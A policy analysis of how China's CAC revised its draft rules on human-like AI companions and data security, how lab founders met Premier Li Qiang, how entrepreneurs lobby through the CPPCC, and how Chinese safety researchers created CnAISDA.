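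- The system has an active ability to recognise emotions.
- What it recognises affects its answers.
- It replies in a "structured empathetic style".

A conversation that met any two of Hong's criteria would count as emotional interaction. If a user tells an AI office assistant that she is exhausted, and the assistant detects this and answers more gently, that single exchange could meet his test. But it would hardly count as a continuing interaction under the final rule. The CAC chose a test based on duration and purpose, so Hong, the best-connected of the known commentators, did not get his definition into the rule, though he may still get it into a technical standard.

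The CAC also had its own reasons to narrow the scope. Before they could know what the comments had achieved, Singer and Sheehan thought officials were unlikely to impose such strict requirements on every chatbot in China, because doing so would damage the country's competitiveness.

### Training on users' conversations

Chinese AI companies normally train their models on users' conversations unless the user opts out, and the national standard for generative AI allows this. The draft would instead have required companies to get each user's separate consent, meaning agreement to that particular use of the data. Geopolitechs predicted that such data would be almost impossible to obtain, and that the requirement could directly affect how quickly companies improved their models.

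The final text requires the companies to get separate consent only when they train on interaction data that is also sensitive personal information. This was probably the rule's most valuable concession. It came after specific, published criticism and changed the provision in the direction the critics wanted.

However, Singer and Sheehan had called the clause a "prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely" on 26 February, six weeks before the CAC adopted the rule. They pointed out that the CAC had spent three years simplifying compliance to avoid holding back Chinese AI. If researchers in Washington could predict the change from the government's priorities, the CAC might have made it without receiving any comments.

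The published texts don't show why the clause was in the draft or why it changed. The drafters may not have understood the burden it would impose until they read the comments. Or they may have included a demand they were ready to drop, which would make the concession look larger than it was. MIIT or the NDRC could also have objected.

The concession helps companion apps less than it helps general chatbots. People tell companion apps about their illnesses and other private matters, and Chinese law treats health information as sensitive. An app that trains on these conversations would still have to separate out the sensitive parts or ask for consent.

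The CAC softened two smaller requirements on training data. The draft called for datasets that reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", and Geopolitechs had asked how a company could turn that into a compliance procedure. The final text drops the phrase but keeps the requirement that data comply with core socialist values. It also still requires data sources to be lawful, but no longer requires them to be traceable.

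### Crisis calls and the two-hour reminder

The draft required a human operator to take over the conversation if a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm. Daum argued that this could make things worse, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the user had thought was private. The requirement also meant that companies needed trained staff available at all hours, and Singer and Sheehan called it "logistically complicated".

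The final text doesn't require a human to take over. When a user is clearly in danger, the provider has to intervene with suitable help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Daum wanted the takeover requirement removed for users' sake, and companies presumably wanted it removed to avoid the cost. We can't tell from the edit which argument, if either, persuaded the CAC.

Even specialist lawyers seem not to have known that the takeover requirement would be dropped. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), dated 1 April, still warned that it might force companies to redesign their products. Nine days later, the CAC adopted the rule without the requirement.

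The CAC also relaxed what providers have to know about their users. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final text requires them to identify safety risks promptly, and several specific duties apply only after they discover a problem. This change also matches an earlier criticism by Geopolitechs, which had warned that the original requirements would be extremely difficult to turn into working procedures.

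None of the known commentators had asked for a change to the two-hour reminder, but the CAC softened that too. The draft required a pop-up or similar notice telling users to pause. The final text lets the chatbot give the reminder in the conversation, and it need only advise users to watch the time. The CAC also dropped a requirement to remind users at first use and at each new login that they are talking to a machine. The full text of the rules applies the two-hour reminder to all continuous use, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence.

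### Minors and the elderly

The rules for minors became stricter in one way and looser in another. The draft would have let a 16-year-old have a virtual boyfriend with a guardian's consent. The final text bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, even with consent. For other human-like services, it requires a guardian's consent only for children under 14.

A commentary in the *People's Daily* defended the ban after the CAC adopted it. It argued that companies had profited from young people's wish for affection, and that virtual relationships could harm their social skills. Several companies had announced limits for minors, but the commentary cited media investigations that found users could often get around the apps' youth modes easily because the apps did not require identity checks.

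If those investigations influenced the CAC, journalists helped make the rule stricter, much as they had with the delivery riders. But the commentary gives only the Party newspaper's explanation, and officials had worried about young people's internet use long before. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, had already listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk.

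The looser part matches an objection published by Geopolitechs unusually closely. It had pointed out that existing privacy law requires a guardian's consent for children under 14, while the draft required it up to 18. A company serving a 16-year-old might therefore need consent from both the teenager and a parent. Geopolitechs also raised the case of a parent who demands the deletion of a 15-year-old's conversations with an AI companion while the teenager objects. The final text lowers the age to 14 and drops guardians' separate right to have a minor's chat history deleted.

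Two changes that match specific complaints are stronger evidence of influence than a general softening. Still, any lawyer, including those at the CAC and the four other agencies, would have noticed the difference in ages when comparing the draft with privacy law. The deletion right is more interesting because removing it was a choice, not just a way to make two laws agree.

The CAC's draft prohibited services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, such as a widow's late husband or absent son. The final text drops this ban and instead requires guidance, clear warnings and help when users ask for it. None of the known commentators had objected to the ban, and Geopolitechs and Mayer Brown both described it without criticism.

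Government policy is a more likely source of this change. In the official explanation published with the draft, Li Qiangzhi, an official at the think tank CAICT, cited a State Council document that calls for faster development of companion AI. The draft encouraged companionship for the elderly, and the final text also promotes childcare and support for people with particular needs. A company that makes companions for old people may have lobbied for the change, but the government already supported developing such products.

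### The data security rule

A third case is the CAC's rule on network data security risk assessment, which requires companies that handle "important data" to assess the risks to it every year and report the results. The rule encourages other companies to assess their risks at least once every three years. It isn't mainly about AI, but the assessments cover AI risks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data, and models that memorise personal information and later reveal it.

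The CAC published the draft in December 2025 and the final text in June 2026, and the rule took effect on 20 August. *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*, from Geopolitechs, compared the two versions and concluded that the government had made things easier for business on almost every contested point while strengthening supervision.

| Provision | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
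| Time to file a report | 10 working days | 20 working days |
| Form of the report | Mandatory template | Sector rules or national standards |
| Outside assessor after a serious incident or risk | Regulators "shall" require one | Regulators "may" require one |
| Assessor who finds a major risk | Must report it to regulators | Must notify the client |
| Overlapping assessments | Results could count towards one another | No such clause |
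| Issuers | CAC | CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security |

The longer deadline and the missing template save companies money without changing what they have to assess. The new rule on assessors is a bigger change. Under the draft, a firm hired to examine a company's data would have had to report any major risk it found to the authorities. Now it only has to tell the company, which may prefer not to inform them.

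One change went against companies. The CAC removed a draft clause that would have let them reuse results from overlapping assessments instead of proving the same thing several times. A scholar from the China Law Society argued that the principle still applies under a higher-ranking regulation from 2024. That may be legally correct, but Geopolitechs notes that there are still no criteria for deciding when one assessment can replace another.

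There is even less evidence here about who asked for what. When the agencies released the rule, a CAC outlet published commentaries by officials and legal scholars close to the drafting. They explain and defend the final text but don't name any company or scholar who requested a particular change. The two added signatures are again a plausible explanation for the changes, especially as MIIT regulates the telecoms industry. But the Ministry of Public Security also signed, and it is hard to see why the police would have wanted companies to report less.

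### Did companies win on cost while the state kept control?

Much, though not all, of the evidence on the three rules suggests that companies won on cost and scope while the state kept its controls. In the rule on human-like AI, the size thresholds for safety assessments are unchanged from the draft, and providers still have to file their algorithms with the state. App stores still have to check that a companion app has completed its assessments and filings before they offer it.

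Some controls became stronger. The CAC's provincial offices can now order an assessment whenever they think one is necessary, and they share the reports with other agencies. The draft required only minors and elderly people to name a guardian or emergency contact when they registered, but the final text extends this to all users. The list of banned political content now also includes subversion, separatism and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Other laws already prohibited most of this, so the additions may have changed little in practice.

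The fines are also new, but they are small for a company like Alibaba. A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), and the maximum doubles if someone's life or health has been harmed. The power to shut down the service is a much more serious threat, and the draft already contained a version of it.

The ban on virtual partners for minors does not fit the summary. It takes a group of customers away from companies, and it has little to do with the Party's control of information. A prohibition on flattering users so much that they become dependent, which was not in the draft, does not fit either. A company that wants people to keep talking to its chatbot has a commercial reason to make it agreeable. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) quotes a law school dean who expects the rule to turn providers away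 from products designed to hold users' attention. On these points, the CAC made the rule more expensive for industry after the consultation.

The state also gave up some control. Under the draft on human-like AI, a provider that discovered a major safety risk to users had to restrict its service, keep records and inform the authorities. The final text drops the duty to inform the authorities but keeps the other two. With the change for data assessors, two final texts within three months removed a duty to warn the government about serious risks. Other laws may still require a report in some cases. These removals would be odd if regulators wanted above all to know what was happening inside companies, though the NDRC promised in November 2026 to make developers disclose safety incidents.

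The final human-like AI rule also drops a promise to prevent "abuse and loss of control" and refers instead to balancing development with safety. The dropped phrase probably referred to chatbots that harm their users, not to an AI escaping human control, so its removal has little bearing on frontier risk. The change does fit the more encouraging tone of the final version, which also promises state support for Chinese algorithms and chips.

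Another description fits the three rules somewhat better. The CAC tended to relax requirements that would have slowed model development or were very hard to carry out, and it became stricter where the harm involved children or emotional dependence. Companies had an interest in the looser requirements, but so did MIIT, the NDRC and a leadership worried about falling behind the United States. When companies' interests conflicted with protecting children, the CAC chose to protect children. This description may not hold for the next rule. It was made to fit only three, and the generative AI rule is well known because the CAC changed it so much.

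The CAC issued all three drafts alone, and other agencies joined it in signing all three final texts. This is consistent with the prediction that rules change more when several agencies are involved, and with Brussee's finding that drafts with more issuers tended to change more. But the signatures don't show whether the other agencies got involved before or after the revisions. They may have demanded changes before they would sign, or the CAC may have asked them to sign a text it had already revised for other reasons.

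The companies' reaction to the human-like AI rule suggests that its narrower scope helped them less than it appeared to. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users of Doubao and Qwen that they would shut down customisable characters on the 15th, the day the rule took effect. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), people had used these characters for language learning and writing exercises as well as role-play. The final text exempts educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so the companies could perhaps have kept some of the characters.

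The rule may not have been the only reason for the shutdown. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao called it a "product adjustment", and an industry observer told them that the companies might also want to spend less on features that earned little. ByteDance stayed in the business, as Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. A separate app also makes it easier to apply the strict rules to companions but not to China's most popular chatbot.

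Uncertainty about the rules' scope would have been another reason for caution. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in a journal of Sun Yat-sen University, argue that the final text still needs to define its main concepts better and say more clearly whom it regulates. Jia and Long had asked for clarity in the first week of the year. Until regulators decide when an emotional interaction becomes a continuing one, a company whose AI language tutor remembers its pupils and asks about their day has little reason to risk testing whether the rules apply.

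## Founders invited to advise the leadership

Lawyers and scholars, not lab founders, led the public debate over the CAC's drafts. The founders' best-documented contact with the state has been with Premier Li Qiang, who leads the State Council. Since January 2025 the heads of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have each taken part in a symposium with him. These meetings clearly show that the founders have access, but they dealt with the economy, and the official accounts don't record anyone raising an AI safety rule.

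### The premier's symposiums

Li holds these symposiums to hear opinions before the government finishes a document or decides what to do in the coming months. In January the subject is the draft Government Work Report, which reviews the past year and sets out plans for the new one. In January 2026 Li also asked for opinions on the draft outline of the five-year plan for 2026–2030. In April and July participants discussed the state of the economy and had no draft to comment on.

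Eight or nine people spoke at each of the three symposiums with full public lists of speakers, and Li responded at the end. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes an account the same day. It merges the speakers' views into a few sentences and gives most of the space to Li's remarks. Xinhua doesn't say who chose the speakers, but the lists suggest that officials want people from many fields.

| Date | Lab founder | Subject | Some of the other participants |
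|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Draft work report | Party secretary of Zhejiang University, two robotics experts, a champion gymnast |
| 19 January 2026 | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Draft work report and five-year plan | Head of CAICT, president of Peking University, a badminton champion |
| 10 April 2026 | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | The economy | A securities firm's chief economist, a finance professor, the chairman of a port company |
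| 13 July 2026 | None | The economy | Chairman of the oil company Sinopec, founder of a retail chain, president of the computer maker Sugon |

Liang was the only speaker from a language model company in 2025. Geopolitechs reports that DeepSeek released its R1 model around noon, just before he left for the meeting. He had kept an extremely low profile until then, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. Officials must therefore have chosen him before R1 made him famous worldwide. Someone in the government had evidently already noticed DeepSeek's work, which counts against the idea that officials invite founders only for publicity.

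The later invitations went to companies that investors had already noticed. MiniMax had recently listed in Hong Kong and was worth nearly HK$120 billion (about US$15 billion), according to *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*, by Zhang Yushuo of the business news service Yicai. Moonshot had just raised at least US$700 million, according to Flanders-China's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*.

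In April, with Yang present, Li urged manufacturers to adopt AI faster. No lab founder spoke in July. ifeng's *At a Key Moment, the Premier Chairs a Symposium* (2026) lists the posts of the speakers, who were four experts and four business leaders. Yet Xinhua's *China's premier chairs symposium on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026) reports that Li again called for faster digital upgrading of factories and for "large-scale commercial application" of AI. His public message about AI evidently didn't depend on a lab founder attending.

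### What the founders said

The official accounts attribute no individual statement to Liang, Yan or Yang. In January 2026 Xinhua attributed to all nine speakers the view that China had achieved a lot in a difficult year. It said they also made suggestions based on their own fields, but did not describe the suggestions. State television had summarised Liang's symposium in much the same way. In April the participants agreed that the economy was off to a solid start, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting on economic situation* (2026).

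Liang's views are slightly better documented elsewhere. Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites meeting minutes in which Liang told investors in 2026 that computing resources were the biggest gap between China and the United States and explained the differences in talent, models and applications. He also mentioned American restrictions on chip sales and China's lower investment. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were authentic. He may have told the premier the same thing a year earlier, but founders have their own reasons to stress how much computing power they need when they are raising money.

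Researchers can't measure preference attainment (how closely policy matches what a founder wanted), let alone influence, if they don't know what he asked for. They can only compare policy with what he has said to other people.

### Did anyone raise safety rules?

The five-year plan is the most likely place to find a link between a founder's visit and safety policy. The final plan, released in March 2026, was the first five-year plan to include AI safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Yan was among those who had commented on the draft two months earlier.

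Many other people could have been responsible for that addition. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, which tests AI systems, spoke at the same symposium. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026) reports that the government also sent the draft to localities and departments across the country. Li told the participants that the plan had to carry out recommendations the Party's Central Committee had already made. The passages on safety may have been in the January draft before Yan or Yu saw it.

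Yan could also have discussed the rule on human-like AI at the symposium, because the CAC was still taking comments on its draft on 19 January. MiniMax makes companion apps, so he had a motive to do so, but there is no evidence that he did. Yang's symposium came too late to influence the rule, because the CAC adopted it the same day.

Xinhua's accounts don't mention safety, but speakers may still have raised it. The accounts leave out what each speaker asked for, so they would probably read the same whether a founder had asked for stricter testing, looser testing or cheaper electricity.

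### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs

On 17 February 2025, four weeks after Liang's symposium, Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies. Liang and Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, were in the audience, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. State media named six speakers, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural company New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the electronics company Xiaomi, but Liang was not among them. The meeting is evidence that Liang had Xi's recognition, but not that he had a chance to give Xi his views.

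Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that his earlier concern about China's lack of advanced chip production had eased. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites his remarks as a sign of renewed optimism in China. The remarks may have given Xi useful information, but they were also welcome news about one of the leadership's main goals, so they don't show whether a founder could have delivered an unwelcome message.

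### Seats in the legislature and the advisory conference

Some entrepreneurs have a more regular way to reach officials than an invitation from the premier. They hold seats in the National People's Congress (NPC) or the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that can't pass laws. Both meet every March, in what Chinese media call the Two Sessions. NPC deputies can submit suggestions and CPPCC members can submit proposals, which the two bodies pass on to the relevant government offices.

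In his introduction to Huang and Chen (2017), *From ‘State Control’ to ‘Business Lobbying’*, the political scientist Thomas Heberer writes that government offices have three months to answer a deputy's suggestion. He cites a count in which private entrepreneurs made up 23 percent of the National People's Congress elected for 2013–2017, behind only Party officials. A seat also makes lobbying look more respectable. An employee of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official organisation for private business, told Huang and Chen that people assume an entrepreneur is pursuing his own interests unless he has a political title, which makes him seem to speak for the public.

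The federation is part of the Party's system for managing people outside the Party. Its Party secretary is a deputy director of the United Front Work Department, which handles the Party's relations with them. But the federation also submits proposals to the CPPCC on behalf of its industry associations and sometimes individual companies.

### Lobbying from inside

Huang and Chen collected all 293 proposals that the federation made to the CPPCC from 2009 to 2016, and interviewed staff of the federation and its local branches. More than half of the proposals served a specific industry, and almost a tenth served a single association or company. Entrepreneurs used 82 of the proposals to question existing laws or policies. The most common request was for financial support (91 proposals), followed by changes in regulation (63) and lower taxes (50).

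The ride-hailing company Didi is the most useful comparison for AI labs. In October 2015 officials published a draft rule that would have required separate approvals for platforms, cars and drivers, and let cities limit the number of cars. The next year Didi's president, Liu Qing, submitted a proposal through the federation asking the government to suspend the rule until it had run local trials. With the CPPCC's help, Didi bypassed the transport ministry and discussed the policy face to face with the State Council's policy research office.

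The final rule, issued in 2016, dropped the limits on prices and car numbers, relaxed the requirements for drivers and vehicles, and left more decisions to local governments. Didi didn't get the suspension it wanted, but it got much of what else it had asked for. This is better evidence of influence than any available for the AI founders, because Didi made a documented request and the text then changed in the direction it wanted. But Huang and Chen acknowledge that they can't tell whether a particular proposal caused a change, and other people could have objected to the same provisions.

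Liu was also unusually well connected. She was not a member of the federation, but her father had served two terms as its deputy chairman. A lab founder without such ties might not have been able to submit the proposal in the federation's name.

A proposal can have a narrower purpose than its title suggests. In 2015, Baidu's founder, Li Yanhong, submitted one whose title was about developing e-commerce. But according to a federation employee, Baidu wanted permission to map roads accurately enough for driverless cars, which private companies weren't allowed to do.

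Entrepreneurs sometimes also ask for stricter rules. Li Shufu, the chairman of the carmaker Geely, wanted the government to make its voluntary guideline on air quality inside cars mandatory. He admitted that Geely and Volvo, which he also chaired, already had the best air quality and that the change would be hard on their competitors. In 2016 the environment ministry published a draft that made the guideline both mandatory and stricter.

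Huang and Chen found that proposals did best when they matched the Party's priorities and came from someone with high political rank. A summary of Huang's 2023 book *Lobbying Within the System*, on the website Pearls and Irritations, names two of the techniques. "Wearing a hat" means justifying a request by citing central policy. "Avoiding obstacles" means leaving out anything that a powerful ministry would resist. For example, car modification companies made more progress after they limited their request to private cars, because the Ministry of Public Security worried about modified trucks and coaches.

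The federation removes many difficult proposals before officials see them. Each draft normally needs approval from two of its three specialist reviewers, then revisions and a discussion among the federation's leaders. In 2016 the number of proposals fell from 74 to 36 because the director in charge had rejected many drafts. According to an internal document, members are "not allowed to submit proposals at will". A high success rate among the remaining proposals would therefore be weak evidence that the ministries are receptive.

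This happened before the technology crackdown of 2020–22, and big internet companies may since have become more careful about what they ask for. But the basic technique should still work for an AI lab. Its founder could ask a body above the CAC for a lighter testing requirement, presenting it as a way for China to catch up with the United States.

### What technology executives have proposed on AI safety

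The best-known AI safety proposals from seat-holders come from executives of older technology companies, not founders of the five frontier labs. Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member who founded the cybersecurity company 360, planned in 2024 to propose that the state regulate AI security. He told *China Daily*, in an interview that 360 republished, that he was worried criminals would use more realistic deepfakes for fraud.

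A year later Zhou asked for flexible regulation that would tolerate some "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports his argument that the government should not restrict models' creativity just to make them more accurate. This is compatible with his earlier request for strict rules on fraud. In 2026 his framework for the industry still included security, but alongside electricity, computing power and talent, according to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026).

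Qi Xiangdong, another CPPCC member and the chairman of the cybersecurity company QiAnXin, called for "safety guardrails" around AI in March 2026. He told China Electronics News (2026) that developers should build in protection throughout a system's life and that the state should set clear compliance boundaries. He was particularly concerned about robots, because a nearby attacker could hijack a robot's signals or install a program on it, and the robot could then injure people.

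Zhou and Qi both sell cybersecurity, so a requirement to protect AI systems would bring them customers. When Qi recommended special protection for robots, he pointed to a defence system that QiAnXin had already developed. Li Shufu had the same kind of interest in cleaner air inside cars. Their advice may still be right, since people who defend computer networks for a living are well placed to notice these risks, but their commercial interest gives them less reason to mention dangers that their products can't prevent.

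Shine's *The slippery slope* reports that in 2025 Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi and an NPC deputy, asked for legislation against deepfakes, and Liu Qingfeng, a deputy who chairs the speech technology company iFlytek, raised the problem of hallucinations. The deep synthesis rule already required labels on misleading deepfakes, so Lei was asking the state to go further with an existing policy. Lei's five proposals in 2026 dealt with humanoid robots and rules for intelligent driving, according to Gasgoo's *2026 Two Sessions* (2026).

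### What official replies look like

No ministry is known to have published a reply to these national proposals, but some local governments publish theirs. In 2026 Hu Zhenquan, a deputy in Shanghai's Putuo district, suggested turning the district into a model for AI and security. The Shanghai Putuo District Data Bureau marked the suggestion "resolved and adopted" in its *Opinion on Deputy Suggestion No. 034* (2026). The bureau promised to work with leading AI security companies and universities on seven subjects, including the security of models and AI agents, and to help AI companies' staff qualify for awards.

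The reply creates work for security companies but no new duty for AI developers. "Adopted" here means that an office has agreed to do something related to the suggestion, not that it has changed a rule. Some of the promised work might have gone ahead without Hu.

Officials in the southern city of Shantou were even more complimentary when the city's business federation proposed a plan for AI and smart manufacturing. In their *Reply to Proposal No. 20260029* (2026), they praised the proposal's foresight, then explained that the city had already made AI a priority and listed it in its guide to industrial development. Officials have an incentive to be polite. People in Shenzhen's local congress told Heberer that government offices there lose points in their annual evaluation if deputies or advisory members are unhappy with a reply.

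### Founders' requests and later policy

The table compares what technology executives have asked for with what the state did afterwards. It includes executives outside the frontier labs because the labs' founders have made so few public requests.

| Request | Later policy | Why the match is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A national system for distributing computing power (Zhou, March 2026) | A State Council meeting in June 2026 called for faster construction of very large computing clusters | American chip controls had already made computing power a priority |
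| Tolerance of some model errors (Zhou, March 2025) | The Supreme People's Court tied providers' liability to fault in September 2026, and the NDRC promised sandboxes in November | Legal scholars wanted room for error too, and 18 months passed before the court acted |
| Support for commercial uses of AI (an executive at the 2026 Two Sessions) | Li called for large-scale commercial use in July 2026 | The government's "AI+" strategy already had this aim |
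| Guardrails and clear lines for compliance (Qi, March 2026) | The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026 | The AI Safety Governance Framework had covered similar ground in 2025 |

Yicai's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* reports Zhou's request for computing power and another executive's proposal on commercialisation. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, carried the headline about the State Council meeting. Three months is a short time for a proposal to change national investment policy, so officials had probably begun this work before Zhou made his request.

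Policy often matched what the executives asked for, but nearly all their requests fitted what the leadership already wanted, as Huang and Chen's findings would predict. The matches are therefore poor evidence that the executives influenced policy.

None of these executives publicly asked the state to relax its political controls on chatbots, although those controls cost companies money. The most valuable concession companies won in the human-like AI rule concerned training data, but no lab founder's request on that subject is public. Some labs have signed voluntary safety pledges, but this does not necessarily mean their founders are asking the state to make them compulsory.

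### Do invitations give founders a voice or bind them to the state?

Liang's case supports the view that the invitations give founders a voice. Officials found him before he was famous, and he understood something they needed to know about. The people Teets interviewed about the Charity Law considered private meetings the most effective way to influence officials, and a founder can be franker in private than in a newspaper. Didi's case shows that a company can use a formal political channel to get past a hostile regulator. A founder who has met the premier may find it easier to do the same.

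The other view is that invitations oblige founders to support the state's goals. Li speaks last and tells the participants what he expects from them. In April he said he hoped entrepreneurs would do more for innovation, jobs and incomes. Xinhua then reports that everyone in the room thinks the economy is doing well. After such an honour, a founder may find it awkward to complain in public about a new rule, or to refuse a ministry's request for help bringing AI into factories.

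The rotation of guests fits this second view somewhat better. Liang, Yan and Yang each attended a different symposium, whereas a premier who wanted detailed advice on AI would probably have invited the same experts back or heard several together. But Li's symposiums cover the whole economy, and officials can get technical advice elsewhere, including at the CAC's closed-door meetings.

Both views may be right. Huang and Chen argue that businesses came to lobby through institutions the Party built to control them, and that the two functions need not conflict because entrepreneurs rarely challenge the Party. A founder may get a hearing on computing power because he doesn't bring up censorship. So far, though, the symposiums are evidence only that founders have access to the leadership, not that they influence safety rules.

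The best evidence that founders have real influence would be a founder getting something officials did not want. If Yang asked for compulsory outside testing of frontier models, MIIT opposed it as a burden on industry, and the next draft included it in his words, the change would be hard to explain as flattery or coincidence. If the speeches were published along with the drafts from before and after a symposium, researchers could check less dramatic requests in the same way.

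Researchers could test whether invitations constrain founders by comparing labs before and after their founders met the premier. If DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot moved towards the state's industrial priorities after the meetings, while similar uninvited labs kept to their earlier plans, that would suggest the meetings had an effect. However, officials may choose labs that are already moving in that direction, and three labs are too few to rule this out. It would also help to know whether officials keep consulting a founder who attends a symposium and then openly criticises a rule. If they do, the invitation would seem much less constraining.

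## Safety researchers as policy entrepreneurs

The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularised the term "policy entrepreneur" in the 1980s, thought that people who champion an idea succeed mostly by having a proposal ready when events make politicians want one. In China, professors, a retired diplomat and the heads of state-backed laboratories have played this role for frontier AI risk. Their work has led to a national institution, and language like theirs now appears in Party documents. But no known binding rule requires Chinese labs to test their models for catastrophic dangers.

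### Official posts and public warnings

Rank matters because Chinese officials choose whom they consult. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership. Tsinghua University is especially well placed, since its professors know both senior officials and foreign scientists. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles researchers whom Western journalists write about less.

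| Researcher | Main posts | Public work on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | Convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; adviser to the State Council; former chair of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance | Signed two of the dialogues' statements |
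| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy; former vice minister of foreign affairs | Led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 |
| Zhang Yaqin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of the national AI governance committee | Warned the UN Security Council about possible extinction |
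| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Argues that safety should advance as fast as capability |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; professor at Peking University | Signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause |
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen; member of the national strategic advisory committee on AI | Co-wrote a 2021 paper with Huang on the risks of artificial general intelligence |

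These posts don't give their holders the power to issue rules, but they do give them a hearing and perhaps some protection. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Soon afterwards, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi's praise may have let him speak more bluntly than a junior researcher would have.

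The Shanghai AI Laboratory offers officials practical help by testing models for dangerous capabilities, which few of them could do themselves. The newsletter Logogram credits it with much of China's best work in this area but is more skeptical of some of its larger claims. Zhou promotes the laboratory's SafeWork research as a way to build safety into a model from the start, but SafeWork's main model was trained much like other frontier models, first on worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

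Concordia AI has no official rank, but it works with institutions that do, such as the Shanghai laboratory. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, calls it a "social enterprise" in *AI Policy in China*. Ng also helped write the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned from scientists around the world. This approach suits the state's preference for expertise over advocacy.

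Some people who warn about AI have something to gain. The Tsinghua professor Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells tools for securing AI systems. Logogram suspects that a few experts comment on safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted scientists, and thinks this is most likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Huang doesn't fit that description, since he wrote in 2015 about machines surpassing the human brain. But the academy he chairs has produced little safety research.

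### How China got an AI safety institute

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that its leaders present abroad as China's AI safety institute. Singer and his co-authors reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They credit a group of policy entrepreneurs and do not identify any one person as the first to propose it.

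In November 2023 Britain held a summit on frontier AI risk at Bletchley Park and invited China, despite objections within Britain. Britain and the United States announced there that they would set up government institutes to study and test advanced models. The announcements gave Chinese experts who had been signing statements with foreign colleagues an example to follow and a reason for their government to want a similar institute.

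In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July the Party's Central Committee, at its Third Plenum, set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some people took this as encouragement, although it did not commit the government to an institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's safety institute.

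In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA opened five months later. The slide shows that he was close to the process, but not that he directed it, because he may have been reporting a name that others had already settled. The evidence for Tencent's influence on the term "deep synthesis" is stronger, because Tencent's researchers published the phrase before officials had used it.

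CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted the event with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. Fu Ying announced there and in a newspaper article that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes.

### Why a network, and what the state gave it

A single new agency would have required the government to choose between Beijing and Shanghai, and between ministries. A network avoided that choice by admitting every serious contender, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also explains the design as political pragmatism. Canada, France and India had already spread the task over existing institutions, so China could cite foreign precedents.

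The China Center for Information Industry Development's membership is harder to explain. The center belongs to MIIT and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, but it had been a minor participant in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or may be there to argue for development against the safety specialists. If the latter is right, the researchers got their institution partly by sharing it with people who had other priorities. The institution's name also puts "safety" first for English readers and "development" first for Chinese readers.

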